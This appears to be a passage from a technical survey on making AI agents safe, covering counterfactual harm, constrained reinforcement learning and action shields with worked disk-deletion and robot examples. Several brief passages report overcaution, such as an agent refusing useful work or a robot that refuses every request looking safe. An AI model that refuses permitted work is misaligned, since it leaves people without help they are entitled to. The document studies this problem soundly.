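*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) shows that protecting others can make language-model agents less helpful. It studied agents that could do each other favors, some of which harmed an absent team. Penalizing harmful favors lowered the harm rate among these risky favors from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the share of favors that agents did also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of those who asked for help fell by the same amount. Feedback that identified the exact code behind a failed test instead let agents keep helping in safer ways.

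### What counts as harm

A penalty for side effects doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that even the quality of the outcome isn't enough, because it also matters what caused it. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients and two treatments for it:

| | Effect | Patients who survive | Patients killed who would have lived untreated |
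|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | Cures 60%, does nothing for the rest | 80% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | Cures 80%, kills the rest | 80% | 10% |

An agent that looks only at survival has no reason to prefer either treatment, but doctors would prefer the first. Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action by comparing it with a default action, here no treatment. If *U* is how well off the person actually is and *U*\* how well off they would have been under the default, the harm is the expected value of

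max(0, *U*\* − *U*)

given what actually happened. The agent then maximizes *U* minus λ times the harm. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar penalty for agents that learn by trial and error.

Penalizing harm is different from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment and finds a trade that would certainly add $10 to her return. If the assistant penalizes variance, it never makes the trade, however much weight it gives to risk, and it may reduce or cancel her investment instead. Penalizing harm would keep it from ever lowering her expected return.

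Richens and colleagues applied the method to a model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from clinical trials. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. They also proved that, under mild conditions, any objective that scores only actions and outcomes will favor needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment, even if the agent retrains. The theorem doesn't establish how likely such a change is.

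Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default level of well-being. On their account, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The person ends up below the default level.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The two accounts can disagree about a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patient's well-being is 0.8 with the untreated illness and 0.2 with the reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, Richens and colleagues' formula gives a harm of 0 because the doctor did just that. If the default level of well-being is 0.8, Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that the doctor harmed the patient, because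 0.2 is below 0.8 and the patient would have been better off without the drug.

Richens and colleagues could answer that this was the wrong default action for the question. They would compare a drug with a placebo to judge whether the drug did harm, and a doctor's decision with standard practice to judge whether the doctor was negligent. With no treatment as the default, the harm is 0.6. This seems fair, but it means that whether an agent did harm depends on the default. If an agent runs the company's usual cleanup script and destroys the only copy of a file, it does no harm compared with usual practice, but a lot of harm compared with leaving the disk alone.

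Beckers and colleagues also have to choose a default, and they accept that reasonable people will disagree about it. Not tipping a waiter could count as harm in the US, where waiters depend on tips, but not in most of Europe. The verdict can also depend on which options the model includes. In their example, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from a crash, and its software assumes that the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a fence, which injures Bob less than the crash would have. If the only alternative in the model was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but prevented something worse. That justification fails if the car could also have alerted Bob and he would have avoided the crash.

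Suppose an agent deletes a file that a scheduled cleanup would have deleted a moment later. The user is no worse off than if the agent had done nothing, so a simple comparison of outcomes would miss the harm. Both accounts can still count the deletion as harm. Beckers and colleagues do this by holding fixed the fact that the cleanup didn't delete the file, while Richens and colleagues use a version of their formula that ignores the agent's effect on the cleanup. Each group reasonably criticizes the other's method. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which effects to ignore gives the modeler a lot of freedom, and Richens and colleagues that their rivals' definition is impractical to compute except in small models.

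### Moral rules for planners

Even with an agreed list of harms, a planner needs a rule for when it may cause them. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, give each action and each fact a moral value and test whole plans against several rules:

- *Do no harm* rejects a plan if it ends with something bad that skipping some of its actions would have prevented.
- The *Asimovian* rule, named after the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, rejects a plan if it ends with something bad that any other plan would have prevented.
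- *Double effect*, an old principle in moral philosophy, allows harm as a side effect but not as a means. Every action must be good or neutral in itself, at least one goal must be good and none bad, no harm may be a means to a goal, and the final state must have a positive total value.

A harm is a means if removing it from the effects of the actions would stop the plan from reaching its goal. This test resembles the formal test of intention. In the trolley problem, someone can pull a lever to send a runaway trolley toward one person instead of five. Removing that person's death wouldn't change what happens to the five, so double effect permits pulling the lever. In a second version, someone can push a big man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body. Without his body on the track, the five would die, so double effect forbids the push. *Do no harm* forbids both actions. The Asimovian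 rule forbids every option, including doing nothing, because some other plan would always have prevented some of the deaths.

Double effect is surprisingly permissive in the disk example. Suppose the free space is worth 10 points and losing a file is worth −5. The loss isn't a means to freeing space and the total is positive, so the agent may delete the file. It may do so even if it could have made a backup first, because the rule doesn't compare the plan with better ones. The total also counts everything true at the end, whether or not the agent caused it. If losing the file is worth −50, the rule forbids deleting it, but if the designer then adds 50 points for the user's other files being intact, the rule permits the deletion again.

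*Do no harm* would rule out both deletions, but it is harder to check than Weld and Etzioni's constraints. The checker may have to consider every combination of skipped actions, and a 20-step plan has about a million combinations. The principle also applies only to the final state, so it allows harm that the agent repairs before finishing, which *dont-disturb* forbids.

### From Asimov's laws to robot constitutions

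Asimov's three laws first appeared in 1942, in the story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a person or, through inaction, let a person come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the other two. Weld and Etzioni mainly formalized the ban on injury. They warned that an agent taking the inaction clause seriously might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

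Language models made it possible to write such rules for robots in ordinary words. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) calls a set of written safety rules a *constitution* and places it at the start of the model's prompt. It also introduced ASIMOV, a large benchmark of text and images that tests *semantic safety*, roughly whether a model has the common sense to recognize what is dangerous or undesirable. In March 2025, one generated constitution raised the alignment score from 68.7% to 80.6%. Today's models may well score higher.

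A constitution is easier to write and change than a reward function, but the model still has to interpret it. Do-no-harm rules for planners are more precise, but someone has to list the harms first. A model can score well on judging scenes and still behave unsafely.

*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a November 2026 survey of robots controlled by AI models, finds that current safety tests don't consistently cover hidden features of the surroundings, irreversible consequences, near misses or long periods of exposure. A robot that leaves a pan of boiling water at the edge of a table may pass a short test because nobody bumps into the pan. The survey also recommends scoring harmless tasks, fixable hazards and forbidden actions separately. Otherwise, a robot that refuses every request could look safe, even if it can't move the pan away from the edge.

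## Learning to act within constraints

A penalty for side effects works only if someone finds the right weight for it. When the weight was too low, the disk agent still deleted files immediately, and when it was too high, the agent did nothing. Designers can instead set a limit, such as losing an irreplaceable file in at most 5% of tasks, and let the learning algorithm find the weight that keeps the agent within that limit.

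### A budget for harm

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds a cost function *C*, which scores harm, and a budget *d* to the usual states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The agent still looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward, but only among policies that satisfy

E[ *C*₀ + γ*C*₁ + γ²*C*₂ + … ] ≤ *d*

In the disk example, let the cost be 1 if the agent loses an irreplaceable file and 0 otherwise, with a budget of 0.05. Deleting at once earns 10 and has an expected cost of 0.2. Backing up first earns 6 and has an expected cost of 0.01. Always backing up leaves most of the budget unused, so the best policy chooses at random and deletes without a backup in a share *p* of tasks:

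0.2*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*) = 0.05

This gives *p* ≈ 0.21 and an average reward of about 6.84.

The budget also implies a penalty λ for each unit of cost. The two actions are equally good when 10 − 0.2λ = 6 − 0.01λ, which gives a λ of about 21. This is also the rate at which a small increase in the budget raises the reward, so raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.06 lets the agent earn about 0.21 more.

Designers may find a limit easier to choose than a penalty, but they should check what penalty the limit implies. If a lost file really warrants a penalty of 50, as in the original example, a limit of 0.05 is too high. The random policy is then worth 6.84 − 0.05 × 50 = 4.34, while always backing up is worth 5.5.

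### Raising the price until the agent complies

The most common way to train an agent under a budget is the *Lagrangian method*, which searches for the price by trial and error:

1. Keep the price λ fixed and update the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.
2. Run the new policy and measure its average cost.
3. Change the price to λ + α(measured cost − *d*), or to 0 if that is negative. The step size α sets how fast the price moves.
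4. Repeat.

Suppose the disk agent starts with a price of 0 and a step size of 40, always picks the better action at the current price, and measures its costs exactly.

| Round | Price | Choice | Expected cost | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Delete at once | 0.2 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | Delete at once | 0.2 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | Delete at once | 0.2 | 18 |
| 4 | 18 | Delete at once | 0.2 | 24 |
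| 5 | 24 | Back up first | 0.01 | 22.4 |
| 6 | 22.4 | Back up first | 0.01 | 20.8 |
| 7 | 20.8 | Delete at once | 0.2 | 26.8 |

The agent keeps switching like this forever. Over many rounds it deletes at once about 21% of the time, so its average cost meets the budget, but in any one round it either always deletes at once or always backs up. Real learners change their policies more gradually, which dampens the swings but doesn't always remove them. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies both updates so that the final policy converges, not just the average of the policies along the way.

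In favorable cases, finding the right penalty weight solves the whole problem. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows that, for steering a language model's responses, a search over all policies can be reduced to a search for this one number. The argument requires a free choice among all policies, including random mixtures, but a neural network can represent only some of them, and training may get stuck on a poor one.

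Measured costs also contain errors. If a policy loses a file in 8% of tasks, a sample of 100 tasks will contain five losses or fewer about 18% of the time, and the policy will seem to meet the budget. More data reduces this sampling error but doesn't correct a biased measurement. If the program that counts lost files misses half of them, the agent settles on deleting without a backup in 47% of tasks, and its true cost is 0.1, twice the budget.

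*Safety as a Budget* (2026) found this problem when training models that handle images and text. When an off-the-shelf program scored harm, its bias determined the penalty for harm, and the budget had little effect. The training method also rescaled scores within each group of responses, which canceled the penalty before it could affect learning. After the researchers corrected the scorer with a few hundred labeled responses and fixed the rescaling, 4.8% of responses were harmful, compared with 8.9% under standard training.

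### Taking small steps

The Lagrangian method guarantees at most that the policy it converges to will satisfy the constraints. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) wanted every policy during training to satisfy them too, because a factory robot can hurt someone before it has finished learning.

Their algorithm, CPO, calculates a new price at each update. It looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward that meets the budget and lies within a *trust region*, the set of policies that differ only slightly from the current one. The trust region is necessary because the agent's data come from its current policy and reveal little about very different ones. If the trust region has size δ, the new policy's expected cost is at most

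*d* + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose a single action. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε. If no step can cost more than 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once ε is above about 0.07.

In the disk example, CPO could start from a policy that nearly always backs up, raise the share of immediate deletions a little at a time, and stop at 21%. With a neural network, it can only approximate each update, using estimates from samples. When the new policy breaks the budget and no nearby policy meets it, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step that only reduces cost.

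Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots. One task rewarded running in a wide circle but confined the robot to a narrower area. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot it. A four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, and then its cost rose faster than the method could raise the penalty. Fixed penalties were also hard to set. With a penalty weight of 1, the same robot's cost was enormous, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

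Later work is less favorable to CPO. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that Lagrangian methods enforced cost limits more consistently than CPO in Safety Gym, a widely used set of simulated tasks. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) points out that trust-region methods can't formally guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training.

### What a limit on the average allows

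Over 1,000 tasks, the best constrained policy in the disk example deletes without a backup about 211 times. It loses files in about 42 of those 211 tasks, and in another 8 tasks where the backup fails. The agent meets its budget, even though it takes an unsafe action in about a fifth of its tasks and has a safer one available each time.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which the best policy takes a costly action half the time, to show that a strict ban on the action would rule out that policy. The argument is good if the cost is wear on a gearbox, but a user whose thesis was among the lost files would probably have preferred the ban.

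Researchers have developed stricter limits. To see how they differ, compare two agents that both lose 0.05 files per task on average:

| | Average files lost per task | Average in the worst 1% of tasks | Share of tasks with any loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 1 file in 5% of tasks | 0.05 | 1 | 5% |
| Loses 50 files in 0.1% of tasks | 0.05 | 5 | 0.1% |

A limit on *tail risk* applies to the worst cases. A common measure is *conditional value at risk*, the average cost over a set fraction of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. The first agent does better on this measure. *SteinGate* (2026) trains agents with a tail-sensitive constraint and also reports the share of episodes that stay within the limit, which an average can hide.

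A *chance constraint* limits the probability of any violation, so it favors the second agent. It becomes very hard to satisfy over long periods. An agent that loses a file in 5% of tasks has a 99.4% chance of losing at least one in 100 tasks, and even one that always backs up files has a 63% chance.

The strictest kind of limit applies to every state the agent enters. In the disk example, it would force the agent to do nothing, because even a backup fails 1% of the time. Such a limit makes sense only where some useful action is certain to be safe. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, get this certainty by assuming that the agent knows exactly how its actions affect the world. They also require a fallback controller that can return the system to a small region already proven safe. Their simulated quadrotor, with ten state variables, stayed safe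 in every test and outperformed the other methods. A household robot or a coding agent rarely has such a complete model of its environment.

### Learning without making the errors first

If each round in the price table covered 100 tasks, the disk agent would lose files in about 80 tasks before it made its first backup. The budget limits the agent's final policy, but the agent learns how harmful deletion is by deleting files during training. This may be acceptable for a language model practicing on text, but *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that unsafe exploration with a physical robot has different kinds of consequences.

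The usual answer is to let the agent make its mistakes in simulation. But the simulation has to include the relevant hazards. An agent trained on simulated disks without directory junctions, for example, would learn nothing about junctions. *SafeDojo* (2026) replaces the hand-built simulator with a learned model that generates video of the predicted results of a robot's actions, and uses these predictions to estimate progress and collision risk. This avoids real collisions during practice, but the robot can only learn to avoid collisions that the model predicts.

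An agent can also learn from recorded data without causing new damage. But a careful administrator's records contain few deletions without a backup, so an agent that learns from them has little evidence of how bad such deletions are. Adding records of accidents helps, if such records exist.

Cautious exploration starts from behavior known to be fairly safe. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues have the agent estimate the lowest future cost still achievable after each action. If its proposed policy would exceed the budget, the method mixes in the action that seems safest. For a disk agent that always wants to delete at once, the share of backups would be

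(0.2 − 0.05) / (0.2 − 0.01) ≈ 79%

which is exactly the best constrained policy. But if the agent wrongly estimated the cost of deleting at 0.04, the method would let it delete every time. The guarantee during training is therefore only as good as the cost estimates, which the agent has to learn from experience.

Methods that estimate where danger begins also need experience close to that point, as *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) acknowledges. This experience is hard to get when accidents are very rare, and collecting it on a real machine is dangerous.

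### How well the methods work

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compares seven constrained methods and one unconstrained method, PPO, on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. It counts a policy as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. The safe method with the highest reward wins.

| Method | Safe | Wins out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores cost) | 12% | 2 |
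| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO with the Lagrangian method | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS (trust region) | 83% | 6 |
| P3O (rising penalty) | 71% | 8 |

The Lagrangian method was the most reliable but seldom earned the most reward, and no method was best everywhere. The ranking also depends on tuning. On a block-pushing task, making PPO's updates more cautious raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS, the previous leader. When the robots had to learn from camera images, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks.

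A "safe" robot in this benchmark can still hit things, as long as its average cost stays below 25. The same applies to constrained training of *vision-language-action* (VLA) models, which take camera images and an instruction in words and output a robot's movements. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, used the Lagrangian method to train one in simulated homes. They compared it with FLaRe, which trains for task success alone, and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts costs from the reward. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average cost per episode:

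| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82%, cost 12.4 | 75%, cost 4.8 | 87%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91%, cost 7.1 | 92%, cost 7.5 | 93%, cost 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 61%, cost 43.4 | 45%, cost 18.2 | 64%, cost 8.1 |

SafeVLA therefore became much safer without becoming less useful. On impossible tasks, FLaRe's average cost rose to 71.7, while SafeVLA's was 2.2. The trained policy also avoided obstacles on a real robot much as it had in simulation. Exposure to hazards during training was important. A version trained in single rooms without the specially chosen hazards had a cost of 5.0 on the first task, and its success rate fell to 65%.

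The limit was 20% of the violations FLaRe committed, or roughly nine per task for fetching. A limit set this way measures improvement over a careless robot, which is useful for research but gives little indication of what a household would tolerate.

Tayal and Nambi tried to avoid weighing reward against cost in every situation. Their method estimates the safety margin at the worst moment ahead, assuming the robot acts as safely as it can from now on. Where that margin is comfortably positive, the robot learns only from the task reward, and elsewhere it learns only to become safer. They counted a success only if the robot reached its goal without any violation. Their method raised the success rate on fetching tasks from SafeVLA's 34% to 49% and lowered the average cost from 9.0 to 5.5. This is a clear improvement, but about half of the attempts still failed or involved a violation.

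Constrained training has so far done less for language-model agents. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GPAgentBench-2K*, built a simulated doctor's office from 2,428 real cases. The agent can question and examine patients, order tests, diagnose, treat, or refer a patient to a specialist. They trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small and now old model, with and without explicit constraints:

| | Correct diagnoses | Required referrals missed | Unnecessary referrals |
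|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% |
| Trained on one combined score | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% |
| Trained with constraints | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% |

The constrained version did better than the combined score on every measure, but it still missed four in five of the patients who needed a specialist. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues capped the penalty for safety violations at 6 to keep training stable. Penalties in different problems aren't comparable, but a cap can prevent the method from enforcing its constraint. In the disk example, an agent whose penalty was capped at 6 would never make a backup. Greater ability doesn't solve the problem by itself. Claude Opus 4.7, which had no special training for the task, made the most correct diagnoses of the 16 models tested (70%) but missed 67% of required referrals.

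### Who writes the cost function

All these methods take the cost function as given. For SafeVLA, Zhang and colleagues wrote rules for five kinds of hazard, including getting stuck in corners, damaging fragile objects and touching dangerous equipment. The cost function assigns 1 to each violation and 0 to any harm the rules don't cover. In the reported totals, bumping into a wall therefore counts as much as knocking a knife off a table.

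Tayal and Nambi had a vision-language model score each camera image instead, on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. People still chose the questions and their weights, and each episode needed a label for whether anything unsafe had happened. When the cost function was a simple collision signal, a robot arm succeeded in 25% of attempts, with an average cost of 1.2. With the detailed scores, it succeeded in 45%, but its average cost rose to 3.5. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) also adds a model's scores to the cost. It reports safety gains, though the scores apparently did not warn of violations in advance.

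An agent can also learn the cost function from people's judgments or behavior. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that human language already reflects limits such as not inciting harm, so a model could learn them from text. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tested learned costs in simulations where the true cost was known. With a limit of 20, its method kept the true cost between 17.8 and 20.7 on six tasks, about as well as an agent trained on the true cost. A rival method exceeded the limit on all six, by as much as 41%. Outside a simulation, nobody could have measured this difference, because the true cost would have been unknown.

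Learned constraints can also be too broad. In one test in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), two existing methods reduced the cost by 91% but kept only 14% and 20% of the unconstrained agent's reward. An agent can't easily tell from a demonstration whether the expert avoided something because it was dangerous or because it was unnecessary.

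Learning the cost function reduces the specification problem when people can recognize harm more easily than define it. Most users could say that losing a wedding video was bad without being able to define an important file. But part of the problem shifts to choosing the examples. If none of them includes a directory junction, the learned function may assign no cost to emptying one, so the agent could delete the live project without exceeding its budget. Someone also has to choose the budget, because examples of good and bad outcomes don't show how many bad ones are acceptable.

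## Checking each action before it is carried out

An agent that stays within its budget for harm can still do something disastrous in a single task, because the budget limits only the average harm. An action filter checks each action the agent proposes and either lets it through, changes it or replaces it with a safer one. The agent can be a neural network that nobody understands, since the guarantee comes from the filter. But the filter needs a way to predict what an action will do and a rule that defines which results are unacceptable.

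### Three kinds of filter

| Filter | What the designer supplies | What the computer works out | What happens to a proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | A model of the states, actions and possible results, plus a temporal-logic rule | The states from which the agent can no longer be sure of obeying the rule | It goes through unless it could lead to one of those states |
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion, plus a function that is positive inside the safe region and negative outside | How fast that function may fall at the present point | The filter changes it as little as possible to respect the limit |
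| Reachability analysis | Equations of motion, the limits of the motors and brakes, the worst disturbances and the unsafe region | All the states from which some control can still keep the system safe | It goes through if the system stays inside that set |

A shield has to look ahead, because an action can make a violation unavoidable without being one. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers. One of the rules that Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, tested says that once a diver is on board, the submarine must surface within 30 steps. Picking up a diver 40 steps below the surface breaks no rule at that moment, but the submarine can no longer get back in time. A classical shield would find this as follows:

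1. Turn the rule into a small monitor that remembers what matters from the past, here the number of steps since the diver came on board.
2. Combine each state of the game with each state of the monitor, and mark the combinations that break the rule.
3. Mark every state in which all the available actions could lead to a marked state. Repeat until there is nothing left to mark.
4. During play, block any action that could lead to a marked state.

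If the model is right and the starting state is unmarked, the shield prevents any agent from breaking the rule. It also never interferes with an agent that would have obeyed the rule anyway. Both properties depend on treating even the smallest chance of a violation as unacceptable. A classical shield would therefore block every action available to the disk agent, since even a backup can fail.

### The robot and the wall

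Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a wall. A suitable barrier function is *h* = distance − 0.5, which is positive while the robot is far enough away. The filter enforces

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*k* × *h*

where *k*, the gain, sets how boldly the robot may approach. At 2 m from the wall, *h* is 1.5. With a gain of 1 per second, *h* may fall by at most 1.5 m each second, so the robot may approach at no more than 1.5 m/s. The limit tightens as the robot gets closer:

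| Distance from the wall | *h* | Fastest permitted approach |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

If the agent proposes 1 m/s at a distance of 2 m, the filter leaves the command unchanged. If it proposes 2 m/s, the filter reduces it to 1.5 m/s. A robot that always drives at the limit approaches the half-meter line without crossing it.

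The calculation treats the filter as always active, but a real computer checks at intervals and holds the speed constant between checks. With a gain of 1, checking every tenth of a second is fine, but if the computer checked every two seconds, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would cover 3 m before the next check and hit the wall.

The robot must also be able to slow down as fast as the limit falls. At 1.5 m/s, a robot that can brake at only 0.5 m/s² needs 1.5² / (2 × 0.5) = 2.25 m to stop, but it has only 1.5 m. The barrier function above would let it reach a state from which it can't stop in time. Reachability analysis accounts for the braking limit and shows that this robot is safe at 2 m only if its speed is at most √(2 × 0.5 × 1.5), or about 1.22 m/s. A designer can use that result to build a better barrier function.

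For one robot on a line, this takes a single formula. For most machines, the standard method divides the possible states into a grid and works backward from the unsafe ones. The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 points per variable, a grid for position and speed has 10,000 cells, while one for a drone with ten variables has 10²⁰.

Yun and colleagues avoid the grid by simulating what would happen if the robot's fallback controller took over from its present state. Their filter allows an action only if the fallback could still keep the robot safe afterward, so a better fallback lets the filter recognize more states as safe. For the drone, a learned fallback could recover from 84% of the relevant states and a hand-designed one from 60%. For a simpler vehicle with three variables, the method found 98% of the largest possible safe set on the slice they compared. Each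 decision for the drone took less than a millisecond.

Removing the filter after the drone had trained with it reduced the share of safe flights from 100% to 0%, because the drone had learned to depend on it. Adding the filter only after training kept every flight safe, but the drone followed its course 41% to 45% less accurately. Designers should therefore keep the filter on both during and after training.

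The guarantee of Yun and colleagues doesn't cover machines whose motion is partly random. For those, the barrier condition can hold only on average. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use such a condition and bound the chance that the robot leaves the safe region within a given number of steps. Suppose the robot at 2 m is meant to keep its distance, its random movement per step has a standard deviation of about 5 cm, and no step takes it more than 10 cm closer than expected. An earlier theorem that they build on then limits the chance of crossing the line to about 2% in 100 steps and 64% in 1,000. Their own version allows larger jumps and adds the chance of one to the bound. Because they also learn the barrier function from sensor readings, the bound applies to the region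 the robot has learned to treat as safe, which may differ from the region that is actually safe.

### Small risks that add up

Shields for uncertain environments often judge each action by its probability of causing harm. With a limit of 5% per action, a shield for the disk agent blocks deleting immediately (a 20% risk of loss) and allows backing up first (1%). These small risks accumulate, so an agent that always backs up first still has a 63% chance of at least one loss in 100 independent tasks (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

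If the 5% limit applied to the whole series, the agent could make five backups, for a total risk of 4.9%, and would then have to stop. To complete 100 tasks, it would need a per-task risk of about 0.05%. Better equipment would help more than a stricter filter. The 1% risk per task is a one-in-five chance that the disk holds an irreplaceable file multiplied by a 5% chance that the backup fails. If the agent makes two independent backups for each task, the risk falls to 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.05% per task and about 4.9% in total, just within the limit.

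Independence is a strong assumption. If all the backups go to one drive and the only danger is a 5% chance that this drive is faulty, the chance of any loss in 100 tasks is about 5% instead of 63%. But if the drive is faulty, every irreplaceable file is lost. A filter that adds up risks therefore also has to account for which of them have a common cause.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that judging actions separately can fail completely. They examined δ-shields, which compare an action's risk with that of the safest action available and block it if the gap is too large. One test used a simulated delivery drone that pursued its reward without regard to safety. The limit on the chance of failure was 20%:

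| Filter | Chance of failure | Share of the drone's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% |
| Classical shield | 0% | 21% |
| δ-shield | 24% | 100% |
| New shield, built during use | 16% | 54% |
| New shield, built from earlier logs | 20% | 66% |

The δ-shield blocked nothing because no single choice looked bad enough. The classical shield was safe but took most of the decisions away from the drone.

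*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) scores the safety of a whole stretch of behavior, such as driving to the next intersection, by multiplying the probabilities that each step is safe. A stretch of 100 steps, each with a 1% risk, scores 0.37. The agent learns to estimate this score from experience. The shield then makes the agent less likely to choose low-scoring stretches, but doesn't forbid them.

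In one of Ascari and colleagues' simulated towns, the car sometimes repeated its last move regardless of the action it chose, so it had to turn away from pedestrians early. With their method, it committed 98% fewer violations than with a shield that checked single steps, or 75% fewer if it had to learn the scores while learning to drive. On a larger map, the car with the single-step shield also committed few violations, but it never learned to reach its destination. Ascari and colleagues assumed that the safety rules were correct and that the sensors made no errors, and they supplied the stretches of behavior by hand.

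### Sharing out a risk budget

Unlike a classical shield, a shield that limits total risk cannot always stop unacceptable agents without interfering with acceptable ones. Suppose a coin flip sends the agent to disk A or disk B, and deleting immediately on either disk would certainly destroy a precious file. The user accepts a 50% chance of losing a file. An agent that would delete immediately on one disk but make a backup on the other is acceptable, but an agent that would delete immediately on both is not. The shield observes only the disk that came up, not what the agent would have done on the other. It lets the unacceptable agent through if it permits immediate deletion on both disks, but if it blocks deletion on either disk, it interferes with an acceptable agent that would delete there.

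Heck and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can guarantee the limit without interfering with at least one acceptable agent. They therefore settle for a shield that permits as much as it can while staying safe. To build it, they start with the classical shield and go through a log of agents' past choices. They add a choice to the permitted list if the worst agent that the longer list would allow still meets the limit.

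The order matters, since permitting deletion on A rules out permitting it on B. The shield also has to wait until a task is over before extending its list. If it extended the list during a task, it would permit deletion on whichever disk came up, and the agent would always lose a file.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoids the dilemma by having the agent commit in advance, with each action, to how it will divide its remaining risk budget among the possible next states. Before the coin flip, the agent could assign 100% to disk A and 0% to disk B, which averages 50%. The shield then permits deletion on A only. An agent that planned to delete only on B would divide the budget the other way. The paper proves that every policy this shield admits is safe and that, under some further assumptions, the agent can still earn almost all the reward that a safe policy could earn.

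Dividing the budget gives the agent many more choices to learn. Goodall and Belardinelli compared their simpler method with an earlier shield that also divides risk among the next states. In their method, an action is allowed if the fallback policy could then take over with a low enough risk of violation, and the risk limits for all the steps must add up to no more than the total budget. Their method earned higher rewards in all four environments. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety level in one environment. Theirs was safe in 95.1% of runs where the target was 96%, and the earlier shield was safe in 98.5% where the target was 99%. Both shortfalls could be due to chance.

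They also discuss how to spread a risk budget over time. Giving every step an equal share is usually too cautious, because most steps need far less than their share. Subtracting an action's whole future risk from the budget counts the same danger again at every later step. They instead subtract only the risk of a violation at that step, then divide the remainder by the probability that no violation occurred. For example, if an agent with a 5% budget takes a step with a 1% risk and no violation occurs, its budget becomes (5 − 1) / 0.99, or about 4.04%.

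### When the probabilities are unknown

Heck and colleagues assume that the shield has the exact probabilities, but usually someone has to estimate them. If a backup method has worked in 100 out of 100 trials, the simplest estimate of its failure rate is zero, and a shield using that number would always permit it. "Robust Shielding" uses a range instead. After those 100 trials, the 95% range is 0 to about 3.6%, and the shield uses the worst value in it. Bringing the upper end below 1% would take 368 trials without a failure.

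In its experiments, shields built on simple estimates often missed the required safety level when data were scarce. The robust shields met it, but agents using them earned less reward until more data were available. With very little data, no robust shield could be built because no policy could meet the required safety level in the worst case. The researchers drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state, which was possible because they had a simulator.

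No amount of sampling can show that something never happens. The paper therefore assumes that every possible result has at least a known minimum probability, so that enough trials would have revealed it. If only one disk in 10,000 had a directory junction, this assumption would be false for any minimum above 1 in 10,000.

Goodall and Belardinelli describe how their method's safety guarantee depends on what the agent knows. If the probabilities are known, the method is safe from the first step of training. If the agent estimates them, the number of visits it needs to each state and action grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so making the error ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many visits. If the agent learns the risks without a model, the guarantee holds only once learning has converged. All three versions assume that danger becomes apparent within a limited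 number of steps.

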